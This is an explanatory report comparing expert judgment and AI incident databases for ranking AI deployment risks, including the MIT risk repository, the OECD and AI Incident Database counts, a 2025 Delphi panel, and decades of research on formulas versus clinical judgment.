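# Expert Judgment and Incident Data in Ranking AI Deployment Risks

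## What does it mean to rank AI risks, and what are the two sources?

An AI risk ranking lists the ways artificial intelligence systems can cause harm, in order of importance. Companies use these rankings to decide which safeguards to build first, regulators to decide what to inspect, and security teams to decide what to test before a chatbot or self-driving car goes into use. Some rankings come from asking people who build, secure, deploy or study AI systems what worries them most. Others come from counting recorded events in which an AI system caused harm. The two methods often produce different orders, partly because people mean different things by "risk" and "important".

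### Risk, harm and "most important"

*Harm* is damage, such as an injury, lost savings, or a wrongful arrest. *Severity* is the size of that damage. A *risk* is a possible harm, taken together with its probability and severity. *Expected harm* is the probability of an event multiplied by the severity of its harm.

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the choice among these. Suppose a regulator has three AI risks to rank. Risk A is a chatbot fault that costs somebody $10,000 about 200 times a year. Risk B is a data leak that costs $1 million and happens ten times a year. Risk C is a collapse of the payment system, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $100 billion.

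| Risk | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | $10,000 | $2 million |
| B | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
| C | 0.001 | $100 billion | $100 million |

The correct order of the three risks depends on what the regulator wants to know. The order is A, B, C by number of incidents and C, B, A by expected yearly loss. By loss in an ordinary year, it is B, A, C, because C causes no loss in 999 years out of 1,000.

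C's place at the top also depends on its yearly probability, which nobody can observe directly. At 1 in 10,000, C only ties with B, and below 1 in 50,000 it drops behind A. A record of past events will probably contain no case of C, so the probability has to come at least partly from somebody's judgment. An error by a factor of ten is enough to change the ranking.

A ranking also depends on whether it measures risk before safeguards (*inherent risk*) or after them (*residual risk*). Suppose B has only ten leaks a year because a filter stops the rest, and without the filter there would be 1,000. B's inherent risk is then $1 billion a year, ten times that of C. A regulator who looks only at residual risk might move money away from the filter that keeps B's losses low. Incident records can show only residual risk, since every event in them got past the safeguards in place at the time.

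Researchers can ask experts about either, though the distinction is less clear in practice. Among large AI surveys, the closest to making it is a panel that MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. Its members judged each risk twice, once under "business as usual" and once with cost-effective safeguards added. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual, but only five with the added safeguards. Catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something comparable. Business as usual already includes today's safeguards, so those ratings also measure a kind of residual risk.

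### What experts supply

*Practitioner consensus* is a ranking of risks shared by people who work with or study AI systems. The simplest way to get one is a vote, in which members of a professional community pick from a list of candidate risks. In a survey, each respondent rates every risk separately. *Expert elicitation* is more structured, and experts are asked for explicit probabilities or ratings. In the MIT and Queensland panel, a type of elicitation called a *Delphi study*, 272 specialists from 37 countries answered anonymously over three rounds.

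Experts need a list of AI risks before they can rank them. A *risk taxonomy* sorts possible harms into named categories, and the most ambitious attempt to merge existing taxonomies is the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases for published classifications of AI risk, asked their authors to suggest more, and followed citations to and from the documents they found. This produced 43 documents. By March 2025 they had added 22 more, bringing the total to 65 documents and 1,612 separate risks, and by June 2026 the collection had passed 1,700 risks.

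To sort these risks, the team started with the existing scheme that fitted best, tried to file each risk under it, and changed the categories when something did not fit, until every risk had a place. The result has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and failures and limits of AI systems. These divide into 24 subdomains, which range from fraud and scams to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Separate labels record whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether they did so on purpose, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

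The repository catalogs risks but doesn't rank them, although some of its numbers look like a ranking. Failures and limits of AI systems account for 26% of the collected risks and misinformation for 4%. Those shares reflect what authors chose to write about and how finely they divided it, not how likely or damaging the risks are. The more useful finding is probably that every list is incomplete. The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains and none covered more than 19, so a panel that votes on one group's list can't rank the risks that group left out.

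### What incident records supply

An *incident corpus* is a collection of recorded events in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Four corpora matter most here, and they work quite differently.

The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, is the incident database researchers use most. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document, and editors decide how to handle it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to answer: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped to produce the event, whether there was harm or a credible chain that nearly led to harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge the AI system's role, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened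 in much the same way without it. They do not investigate whether each claim is true, so the database is strictly a set of public allegations.

It also separates *reports* from *incidents*. A report is one document, while an incident is the event that one or more documents describe. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite a March 2026 tally of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. The database's page on *Large language model developers* shows 45 reports for a single school shooting in British Columbia, whose suspect had described gun violence to ChatGPT, and one report each for several other incidents. Ranking risks by reports therefore ranks them by press attention. Reports and incidents are easily confused. Slattery and colleagues credit the database with more than 3,000 "real-world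 instances" of harm or near harm, a figure that fits its reports at the time but is far too high for its incidents. In late 2026 the incident numbers had reached at least 1836. The database likely holds somewhat fewer incidents than that, because editors retire a number when they merge two records of the same event.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost wholly automated and takes no submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model removes groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then read the individual articles and change a group's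 label if most of its articles point to a different one. On December 1, 2026, the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest project that Charlie Pownall started. The public submits cases through its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form, and reviewers check them against the project's criteria. The project accepts controversies as well as incidents and, according to the form, is particularly interested in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. Its current size is hard to determine because the figure that circulates, "1,000+", is old. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes that figure from the project itself.

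The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its events from the AI Incident Database. It began as a tool that Mylius (2025) built and described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The tool uses a language model to sort each incident into the MIT repository's categories and score its harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page describes a severity scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). MIT Sloan reported over 1,400 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. Because the tracker and the database cover the same events, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

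### Near misses and potential harm

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident and found that they differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act reserve the word "incident" ("serious incident" in the Act) for harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also include some events that have not caused harm.

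Incident databases also differ in which near misses they include. Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because its safeguard worked. They put vulnerabilities that exist only in a research paper into a separate class of "issues". AIAAIC's looser definition covers any sudden public event that "causes or potentially causes harm".

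The OECD classifies potential harm separately from incidents, as a *hazard*, which is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. In practice this category is very broad. The hazards dated December 1, 2026 include a Danish central bank warning about cyber risks and a stress test by the credit rating agency Fitch in which no company had actually lost its rating. Neither describes an AI system doing anything. The AI Incident Database would treat them as issues at most, so the OECD's 19,533 entries and the database's 1,800 or so are not counts of the same thing.

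*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare direct measurement of how much the definition of an incident alone can matter. It catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools as well as text, and records that 184 of them had a real consequence for a real party. Requiring actual harm would therefore remove 62% of the registry, and most of the records removed would be security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. Only five of the 285 records from that source involved harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. A type of attack that researchers have often demonstrated but criminals have seldom used could therefore rank near the top of a list that counts every disclosed event and near the bottom of one that counts only harm, even if nobody disputes the facts.

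### Experts also choose what to count

Incident counts, like expert rankings, depend on expert judgment, because counting incidents by risk requires categories and experts define them. The AI Incident Database supports several taxonomies, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that its records are labeled inconsistently. The practical option for a full count by type of risk is the MIT tracker, in which a language model sorts incidents into categories that researchers distilled from other researchers' lists.

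Redrawing categories can change a ranking even when the incidents stay the same. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. The largest are scams (27), political influence operations (25), and errors in legal and other formal records (19). Synthetic sexual imagery has 12 incidents, as does a group for other misuse of people's identity, privacy or likeness. Merging these two groups would be reasonable, and the combined group of 24 would rank third. Atherton warns against treating the groups as measures of how often harms occur. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, by OECD analysts, uses a different division, with 14 themes.

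Hardly any incidents can be recorded under some risk categories. The MIT scheme has subdomains for "competitive dynamics", the pressure on AI developers to cut corners in a race, and for "governance failure". Both may be serious, but neither looks much like a specific event with a date, a victim and an identifiable AI system, which is what the AI Incident Database requires. Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past events as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a low count in such a category mostly reflects the entry rules, and it would stay low even if the experts who worry about the risk were right.

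## Where do experts and incident records disagree?

Expert judgments differ most from incident records on two groups of harms. Fraud is very common in the incident databases, but experts rate other risks as more severe. Experts worry a lot about weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power, which rarely appear in the databases. Neither gap by itself shows that the experts are wrong.

### What developers, researchers and news reports mention

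Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). They sorted three collections into the seven domains of the MIT repository. For developers' views, they used model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where developers describe their AI models. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, and 64,116 of them had a section on risks. Most of those sections held only the site's template text, but 9,668 cards had real content, which yielded 37,401 mentions of risks. For researchers' views, the team used the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, and for actual harms, the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

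OpenAI's language model GPT-4o sorted the developers' mentions and the incidents. It labeled each item three times, and a label counted only if it came up at least twice. As a check, GPT-4o also sorted the repository's risks, which human coders had already labeled, and it agreed with the coders 83% of the time.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% |
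| System failures and limits | 37% | – | 24% |
| Both of the above | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

(The researchers' 40% is what the other five domains leave over.)

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have "blind spots" for malicious use and misinformation. They attribute this to the harms' dependence on human behavior, which is hard to foresee. Their explanation draws on *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the catalog. Velázquez and colleagues sorted the same database with a taxonomy from Google DeepMind and traced most incidents to how people interact with AI systems.

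That finding looks inconsistent with the 2% for human-computer interaction in the table because the two schemes define interaction differently. DeepMind's definition includes how easily people can use a model for malicious ends, so a scam can count. The MIT domain covers only overreliance on AI and loss of human control. The choice of scheme also affects the results for developers. DeepMind's scheme has no category for system failures, and when Rao and colleagues applied it to the developers' risks, representation and toxicity made up over 62%.

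### Are these gaps really blind spots?

Experts and incident records could disagree for at least three reasons. The experts may be wrong, reporting may skew the records, or the experts may foresee harms that have not happened yet.

Rao and colleagues choose among these according to the direction of the gap. Researchers mention socioeconomic and environmental harm far more often than news reports do. The paper calls this emphasis forward-looking, because such harms build up slowly and seldom become news. When researchers mention a harm less often than news reports do, the paper calls it a blind spot. Either reading may be right, but the shares can't support both. If news coverage is too patchy to show that researchers overrate inequality, it may also be too patchy to show that they underrate fraud. The paper's confidence intervals don't resolve this, because they account for chance but not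 for how each collection was compiled.

Researchers' apparent neglect of malicious use also mostly disappears if we leave out the socioeconomic and human-computer interaction domains, which the incident records hardly cover. Malicious use then makes up 17 of the remaining 75 percentage points for researchers and 22 of the remaining 94 for incidents, or about 23% in both cases. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a researcher who lists ten more risks about inequality lowers the share for fraud without caring any less about it.

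The evidence of disagreement is stronger for misinformation, which accounts for 8% of the researchers' risks and 14% of the incidents. Some of that gap may come from the labeling, though, because humans labeled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labeled the incidents. In the 83% check, GPT-4o put 26 risks under misinformation that the humans had put elsewhere. That is a lot compared with the total of about 58 risks that the humans had labeled misinformation, even if GPT-4o also left out some of those 58.

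For developers, the gap in malicious use (4% against 22%) is too large for this kind of arithmetic to remove. But model cards are an odd source for a ranking of risks. The team's instructions to GPT-4o describe its input as coming from a "Risks, Bias and Limitations section". Developers filling in a section with a heading like that will mostly write about bias and limitations, and those two topics account for most of the 81% in the table.

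Developers also copy risk sections, and 96% of those the team found were exact duplicates of another card's. Rao and colleagues say they kept the duplicates for the comparison because the same risk can also appear in several research papers or news reports. Yet they give the same shares, 44% and 37%, for the 2,863 distinct risks left after they removed duplicates. Cutting the collection by more than nine-tenths would probably have changed at least one of those figures, so it is unclear which count the published shares describe. If they describe the distinct risks, copying matters less than it seems to.

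A more basic problem is that the developers mostly work on different kinds of AI from those involved in the incidents. According to Rao and colleagues, language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, and only 17% of the risks in their catalog involve outputs other than text. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of incidents. A developer who uploads a model for sorting customer emails has no particular reason to warn about deepfake investment scams.

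The wording of the cards is better evidence of a blind spot than the shares are. One entry, for a text-to-video model, warns only that the model "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that this could lead to many different harms and is too vague to help anyone prevent them. The warning doesn't mention fraud, though the developer had reason to consider it.

### The 2026 panel and the incident tracker

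The Delphi panel of late 2025 is a fairer test than model cards and published taxonomies because, unlike them, it was meant to rank risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), panel members rated the severity of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains from 1 to 5 over the years to 2030. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents into the same 24 subdomains, so its records can be compared directly with the panel's ratings.

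The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The AI Incident Database shows an earlier run of the same classification, covering 988 incidents. It lists only the largest categories, but subtracting their counts from the totals gives limits for the others. Of the 283 malicious-use incidents, for example, 193 are fraud and 84 are disinformation or surveillance, which leaves six for weapons and cyberattacks.

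| Risk | Panel's mean severity (business as usual) | Incidents (of 988) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 8 at most |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 40 at most |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 6 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 40 at most |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 105 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | outside top five | 253 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | outside top five | 193 |
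| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | outside top five | 115 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | outside top five | 84 |

The limit of 40 is the combined total for eight subdomains, so the true figures for competitive dynamics and power centralization are probably much lower. False information is the only subdomain in the top five of both lists. The order within the panel's top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth.

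The incident counts change quickly. A later snapshot from the MIT AI Risk Initiative includes 329 fraud incidents out of about 1,220, a total inferred from its percentages. By then fraud had overtaken capability failures and made up more than half of the incidents added since the earlier run. On the tracker's current overview page, malicious use is still the largest domain, followed by system failures.

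Labeling errors are unlikely to explain gaps of this size. In a pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared labels from eight language models with those from two human reviewers. When assigning domains and subdomains, most models matched the humans' agreed labels about as often as the humans had matched each other. The pilot used only 10 incidents, so changing one label moves the result by ten percentage points, but no plausible error rate would account for the difference between six incidents and 193.

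A more serious objection is that the table compares severity with frequency, and a frequent harm can be small. However, the panel's scale appears to cover total harm over the period, since Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion on the grounds that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. If so, a very common harm should score high even if each case is minor. Some panelists may have pictured single events instead, in which case the two columns measure different things.

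### What could explain each gap

**Weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.** Foresight is the most natural explanation, since the panel rated what might happen by 2030 and the database records what has already happened. Gaps in reporting could contribute too, particularly for cyberattacks, because a victim may never learn that the attacker used AI. Expert error is also possible. Panelists rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. But that can't be the full explanation, because this category still came first, chosen by 26.8%, when all the panelists could pick their top three concerns from the full list.

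The count for dangerous capabilities is low partly because the category describes a capability rather than an event. If somebody uses an AI system's hacking ability to break into a hospital, a classifier that has to choose one label could reasonably choose cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues note that the two categories overlap in practice.

The database's entry rules keep incident counts for power centralization and competitive dynamics low whether or not the experts are right. Data on wages, market shares or the speed of safety testing would test the experts' judgment better than incident counts would.

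**Fraud** is the risk that the experts are most likely to have ranked too low. The incidents are numerous, their share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and if the panel's scale covers total harm, small losses to many victims should count. But fraud was on the panel's list, so the members who rated it didn't overlook it, and they may have been right to put other risks higher. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment makes an easy news story, and the use of AI is obvious, so the database may contain an unusually large fraction of the scams that happen. Data on dollar losses would help settle the question, but incident counts don't include it.

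**Lack of capability or robustness.** This category covers almost any malfunction, from a robot injuring a worker to a chatbot getting a sum wrong, so it could plausibly have a high count and a modest severity rating. The panel may also expect AI systems to become more reliable. The category's share of incidents in the tracker fell between 2021 and 2025, which partly supports that view, but a share can fall just because fraud is growing. The number of incidents in the wider system failures domain seems to have stayed roughly level between the two snapshots, at 261 and then about 270, which supports the panel less than a real decline would.

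Developers mention discrimination more than any other risk, and it has the third-highest incident count, but it is outside the panel's top five. The count is uncertain. The 27% that Rao and colleagues report implies about 235 incidents of discrimination and toxicity among 869, while the database's own page shows 219 among 988, so the two classifications must disagree about some of the same events. The gap between the incident records and the panel's ranking is probably larger than it looks, because people turned down for a job or a loan by an algorithm often don't find out why, and their cases may never be reported. One panelist put the yearly cost of unintentional bias in hiring, insurance and lending at over $2 billion, which would count as 4 ("severe") on the panel's scale, higher than the average rating of any risk in the table.

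The panel ranked overreliance and unsafe use 20th by severity but eighth among its top concerns. The whole human-computer interaction domain, which includes this risk, accounts for only 2% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified. That small share fits the severity ranking fairly well but fits the list of concerns badly. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the panel's two rankings may differ because risks outside a panelist's own field come to mind more easily, or because the severity scale leaves out some of what worries people about depending on AI.

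## What did research on actuarial prediction find?

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well as the experts and often better. Most of the studies concern judgments about people, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, what grades a student will get, or what illness a patient has. Experts and formulas normally start from the same facts about a case, so the studies mainly compare ways of combining those facts, rather than comparing people with data.

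*Clinical judgment* means combining the facts in one's head, in any profession. An *actuarial method* combines them by a fixed rule derived from earlier cases with known outcomes. Some formulas in this research are cruder, with weights chosen without looking at any outcomes. *Mechanical prediction* covers both actuarial methods and these cruder formulas.

### From parole boards to Meehl

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and number of previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable or unfavorable according to experts. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success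 on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

A formula can contain a lot of expert judgment. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were subjective, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and Wittman chose the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier studies. Across the 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which should have helped their score.

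The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one, and a later correction changed that one to a tie.

Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison. Both methods have to use the same data, and researchers have to test the formula on fresh cases instead of the ones they built it from. Without fresh cases, the formula gets credit for fitting chance patterns that won't appear again. Many studies have broken the first condition by giving the clinicians more data. In 1943, for example, Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counselors had both of those, several more tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation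 did, and men's grades less well.

### Goldberg's 861 patients

The best-known single comparison uses the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of 11 scores. Lewis Goldberg looked for a rule that would separate psychotic from neurotic patients. The best one he found adds three of the scores, subtracts two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is high enough. He tested it on 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Meehl had collected their profiles and asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge all of them. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complex patterns among the scores, which a simple sum should miss.

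*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reports that the psychologists were right 62% of the time on average, the best of them 67%, and the five-scale sum 70%. Since 53% of the patients were neurotic, calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53% of the time. The average psychologist beat that baseline by nine points, and the five-scale sum beat it by 17.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the accuracy at each site as a correlation, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. The rule beat the typical judge at six of the seven sites and lost narrowly at the other, by 0.39 to 0.43. The best judge beat the rule at three sites, but who that was varied from site to site, so a hospital could not have known in advance whom to trust.

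Judges were still less accurate than the rule after 4,000 practice judgments. They were less accurate even after researchers showed them the rule's answer for each patient, though they could have matched it by copying.

Other medical studies found larger differences. Leli and Filskov tested a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction. It classified 83% of new cases correctly, compared with 58% to 63% for groups of clinicians who had the same test results. Einhorn asked pathologists to examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, record specific features, and then rate the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival, so the pathologists had identified useful information but combined it poorly in their ratings.

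### What the meta-analyses add

Single studies can mislead, particularly when researchers pick the task. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behavior. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6%, while the two had similar accuracy in the rest. A difference counted as clear if it was at least about as large as the gap between 60% and 50% correct.

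In nearly half the studies neither method had a clear lead, so the popular claim that formulas beat experts is only about half right. The 6% is the low end of a range, since other ways of analyzing the same studies put the clinicians clearly ahead in up to 16%. Grove and Meehl would count a tie as a win for the formula because formulas are cheaper to use. That seems fair when the formula and its data are already available, but less so when getting the data is the main expense.

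The eight studies in which clinicians did better than the formula have no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl suspect that these results were due partly to chance and partly to clinicians often having information that the formula lacked. Training and experience made almost no difference to how clinicians compared with the formula. Clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included an interview.

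Later syntheses mostly agree. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) collected 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous group of studies. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covered hiring and college admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. Its averages are again correlations between predictions and outcomes.

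| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Not all of these formulas meet Meehl's fresh-cases condition, so Kuncel and colleagues also estimated how well the formulas would predict outcomes for new applicants. Under the strictest correction, the formula lost its advantage on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better on either. The near-tie in the last row is weak evidence because the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. In one of the studies behind that figure, with 38 students, faculty ratings predicted better than the formula (0.74 versus 0.54).

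The most useful objection comes from a medical review, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), which attributes differences between rules and doctors mainly to where each draws the line between "ill" and "healthy". A rule with a low threshold misses fewer sick patients but raises more false alarms. Whether that makes it better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure. The objection applies less to correlations like those in the table, which don't depend on a cutoff.

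Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) describe the evidence for mechanical methods in hiring and education as robust, but say that practitioners and policy makers seldom use them.

### Why do experts lose?

Goldberg found a way to measure how much of the problem is inconsistency. For each of the 29 psychologists, he fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' true diagnoses. This model of the judge weights each score as the judge does on average, but it applies those weights the same way to every patient. When Goldberg used the models to diagnose the patients, 25 of the 29 did better than the judges they were based on. Most also did better than their judges on new patients when he built them from only a tenth of the cases.

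This seems paradoxical, because the model knows nothing that the judge doesn't. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows how it can happen:

Judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + extra insight

Model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the scores. G measures how well the judge's weighting matches the best one, and Rₛ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own weighting. Extra insight is whatever the judge gets right that no weighted sum could capture, such as a predictive pattern among the scores.

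For the typical psychologist, Rₑ was 0.46, G was 0.68 and Rₛ was 0.77. Imperfect weights therefore cut accuracy from 0.46, the best formula's score, to 0.31, the model's score. Departures from those weights cut it further to 0.24, and extra insight raised it to about 0.28, the judge's score. The model beats the judge by 0.03 because the judge's insight recovered less accuracy than inconsistency lost. Poor weighting accounts for most of the gap between the judge and the best formula.

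Averaging judges' ratings also removes noise, because it cancels errors that differ from one judge to the next, but it doesn't remove errors they share. The average of all 29 judges' ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical judge (0.28) or the typical model (0.31), which supports using panels and surveys. But it closed less than half of the gap between the typical judge and the five-scale rule, which scored 0.44.

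Scarce feedback probably contributes to the poor weights. Most professionals never systematically learn how their predictions turned out, and some predictions are self-fulfilling. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers are bad tippers, serves them carelessly, and gets the small tip he expected. But better feedback might not help much. Grove and Meehl found mixed evidence, and where feedback did help, it mostly brought weaker clinicians up to the level of better ones without making them more accurate than the formula.

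### Equal and random weights

Dawes showed that good formulas often don't need precise weights. For each of several prediction tasks, he and Bernard Corrigan drew the size of every weight at random 10,000 times, keeping only the direction of each factor (higher test scores still counted in an applicant's favor). They also tried giving every factor the same weight.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted formula, new cases |
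|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights beat the judges on every task and did about as well as, or better than, the models of the judges. So the models probably succeeded because the experts knew whether each factor raised or lowered the outcome and the models applied the weights consistently, not because the experts' weights were especially good.

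The admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years. With so few students, the true figure could plausibly be as high as the 0.48 for equal weights. The other rows don't have this problem.

Equal weights also beat the fitted formula on three of the four tasks, though not on the psychiatric one. The amount of data probably explains much of this. Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per factor before they do better than equal ones. The psychiatric study had 861 patients for 11 factors, but the Illinois study had only 90 students for 10, so a fitted formula there would have picked up a lot of chance patterns.

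Before weighting factors equally, we have to put them on a common scale. Dawes mentions two applicants to graduate school, one with an entrance exam score of 750 and a college grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades irrelevant, since exam scores vary by hundreds of points and grades by less than one. Instead, we can measure how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) each applicant is from the average on each factor. Suppose exam scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

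| Applicant | Exam | Grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (750, 3.3) | +1.33 | −0.80 | +0.53 |
| Second (680, 3.7) | +0.40 | +0.80 | +1.20 |

The second applicant ranks higher, and would still do so unless the exam counted for more than 1.7 times as much as grades. Rough weights work because moderate changes to them leave most orderings the same. The exceptions are cases where the totals are close, or where one candidate is much better on one factor and much worse on another.

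Choosing the variables matters more than weighting them. On the psychiatric task, equal weights scored 0.34, while Goldberg's rule, which also just adds and subtracts scores but uses only five of the 11, reached 0.44. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that success depends on picking the right variables and adding them up correctly. Dawes thought that people are good at picking the variables but bad at adding them up.

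The same division of labor can work when there is no outcome to predict. In the 1970s, people in Denver disagreed about which bullets the police should carry. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, and they named three criteria, which were stopping an attacker, not causing serious injury, and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. The case shows that equal weights can settle a dispute, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate, because there was no right answer to check the choice against.

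A formula can predict better than experts and still predict poorly. One dean complained to Dawes that the difference between a formula's correlation of 0.4 and the committee's 0.2 hardly mattered, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that the rest may be impossible for anyone to predict.

### When can an expert beat the formula?

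One of the three exceptions Dawes, Faust and Meehl allow is prediction from a well-supported theory. For example, an astronomer can predict where a planet will be next year without a table of past cases. For this kind of prediction, Grove and Meehl require a fairly complete theory, an expert with access to the variables in it, and instruments that measure those variables accurately. They think no social science meets any of these conditions.

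Tests have given little support to the idea that experts recognize complex patterns that a simple formula misses, though it is plausible for something like reading a facial expression. The MMPI was supposed to be a clear example, but the psychologists' extra insight added about 0.05. Grove and Meehl also point out that complexity isn't a good reason to trust intuition. If a supermarket priced groceries by a complicated formula, shoppers would want a calculator even more than they do now.

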